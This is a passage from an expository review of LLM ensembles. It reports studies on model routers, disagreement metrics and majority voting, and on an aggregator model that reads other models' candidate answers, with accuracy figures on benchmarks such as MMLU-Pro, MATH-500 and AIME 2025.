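All three ceilings are well above the best model's accuracy, so the main obstacle was choosing the right answer. Chen trained three routers, programs that predict from the question which of 15 models to ask, and also let a language model choose. On a mix of easier benchmarks, choosing perfectly for each question would have added 4.4 points to the best model's accuracy. The best router captured 9% of that gain, a result compatible with zero, and the language model always chose the model that was strongest overall.

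### Disagreement measures that track accuracy

People who build panels often look for models that disagree, hoping their errors will cancel. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested this with 30 models on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The vote beat the best member in 9.98% of the 4,060 possible trios. That comparison favours the best member, because Kim identified it on the same questions. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 18.71% of trios.

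Trios with more disagreement gained less from voting, with a rank correlation of −0.67. This does not mean that disagreement does harm, because less accurate models also disagree more. A trio's best and average accuracy accounted for 92% of the variation in its disagreement. Another measure, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the average error rate, so selecting models by it mostly selects weak ones.

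For any two models,

average error rate = share both get wrong + ½ · share only one gets wrong

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and are both wrong on 12% of questions, exactly one of them is wrong on another 16%. At a fixed average accuracy, disagreement rises by two points for every point that shared failure falls, so either measure can be calculated from the other. After Kim controlled for accuracy, trios of models with more shared failures gained less from voting, with a correlation of −0.43. The relationship was much weaker on hard questions, where a panel would be most useful.

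### A model that reads other models' answers

Another model can read the candidate answers and write the final answer, replacing the vote count. Kim (2026) tested this in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* on 200 questions that require combining several facts. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the final answer either directly or after reading candidates from three other models. In the two controls, it read either a single candidate, with the other two slots empty, or the same candidate three times.

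| Accuracy (%) | Direct | One candidate | One candidate, three times | Three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original candidates | 46.5 | 45.2 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| Stronger candidates | 46.5 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 62.0 |

Luna scored five points lower after reading the original candidates than when answering directly, and 15.5 points higher after reading the stronger ones. The two controls give different estimates of how much of this improvement comes from having several candidates. Compared with one candidate, three candidates lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in the original panel and raised it by 6.7 in the stronger one, a change of 10.3 points. Compared with the repeated candidate, three candidates raised accuracy by 2.7 points in the original panel and 3.3 in the stronger one, a change of 0.7.

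The controls differ because repetition itself affects the final model. Repeating an original candidate lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, while repeating a stronger one raised it by 3.3. In an exploratory breakdown, the harm came mainly from repeating wrong answers and the benefit from repeating right ones, which would fit if Luna counts repetition as evidence for an answer.

A more practical comparison is with the best candidate alone. In a separate run, the strongest of the new models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 61.5% on the same benchmark. The runs are not exactly comparable, since Luna's direct score was 44.5% in that run, but they suggest that one good model accounts for nearly all of the gain. The stronger candidates could also reason at much greater length, with a limit of 65,536 tokens compared with 1,024.

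A model can also rely on candidate answers even when it has better information. On a second benchmark, Luna scored 91.0% when it read the source documents, 74.7% when it read only candidate answers based on them, and 80.7% when it read both. On the first benchmark, adding candidate answers to the documents barely changed the score, from 65.6% to 65.7%.

### Where panels help

Panels do better when their members are about equally accurate. Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared a panel of three different models with three samples from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples. The mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average and was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

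As in the Netflix blends, a much weaker model can also help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a strong model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Taking more samples from this model alone makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. A weaker model gives the right answer 30% of the time and that same wrong answer 10% of the time, with the rest spread over many other answers. If each model supplies half the samples, the right answer gets 35% of the votes on average and the wrong one 27.5%.

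Komiyama and colleagues found that, in the limit of many samples, a weighted vote of GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Nano-9B reached 93.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 90.0% and about 73% for the models alone. The gain over GPT-OSS-20B is one problem out of 30, and the weights were fitted to the same problems. In a fairer test, they learned the weights on the 2024 contest and applied them to the 2025 one. Of 165 combinations of three models, 106 did at least as well as their best member.

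A panel that only matches its best model can still be useful to someone who does not know which model that is. With a few dozen graded questions, that person can instead identify the best model, then check on further questions whether adding the others improves on it.
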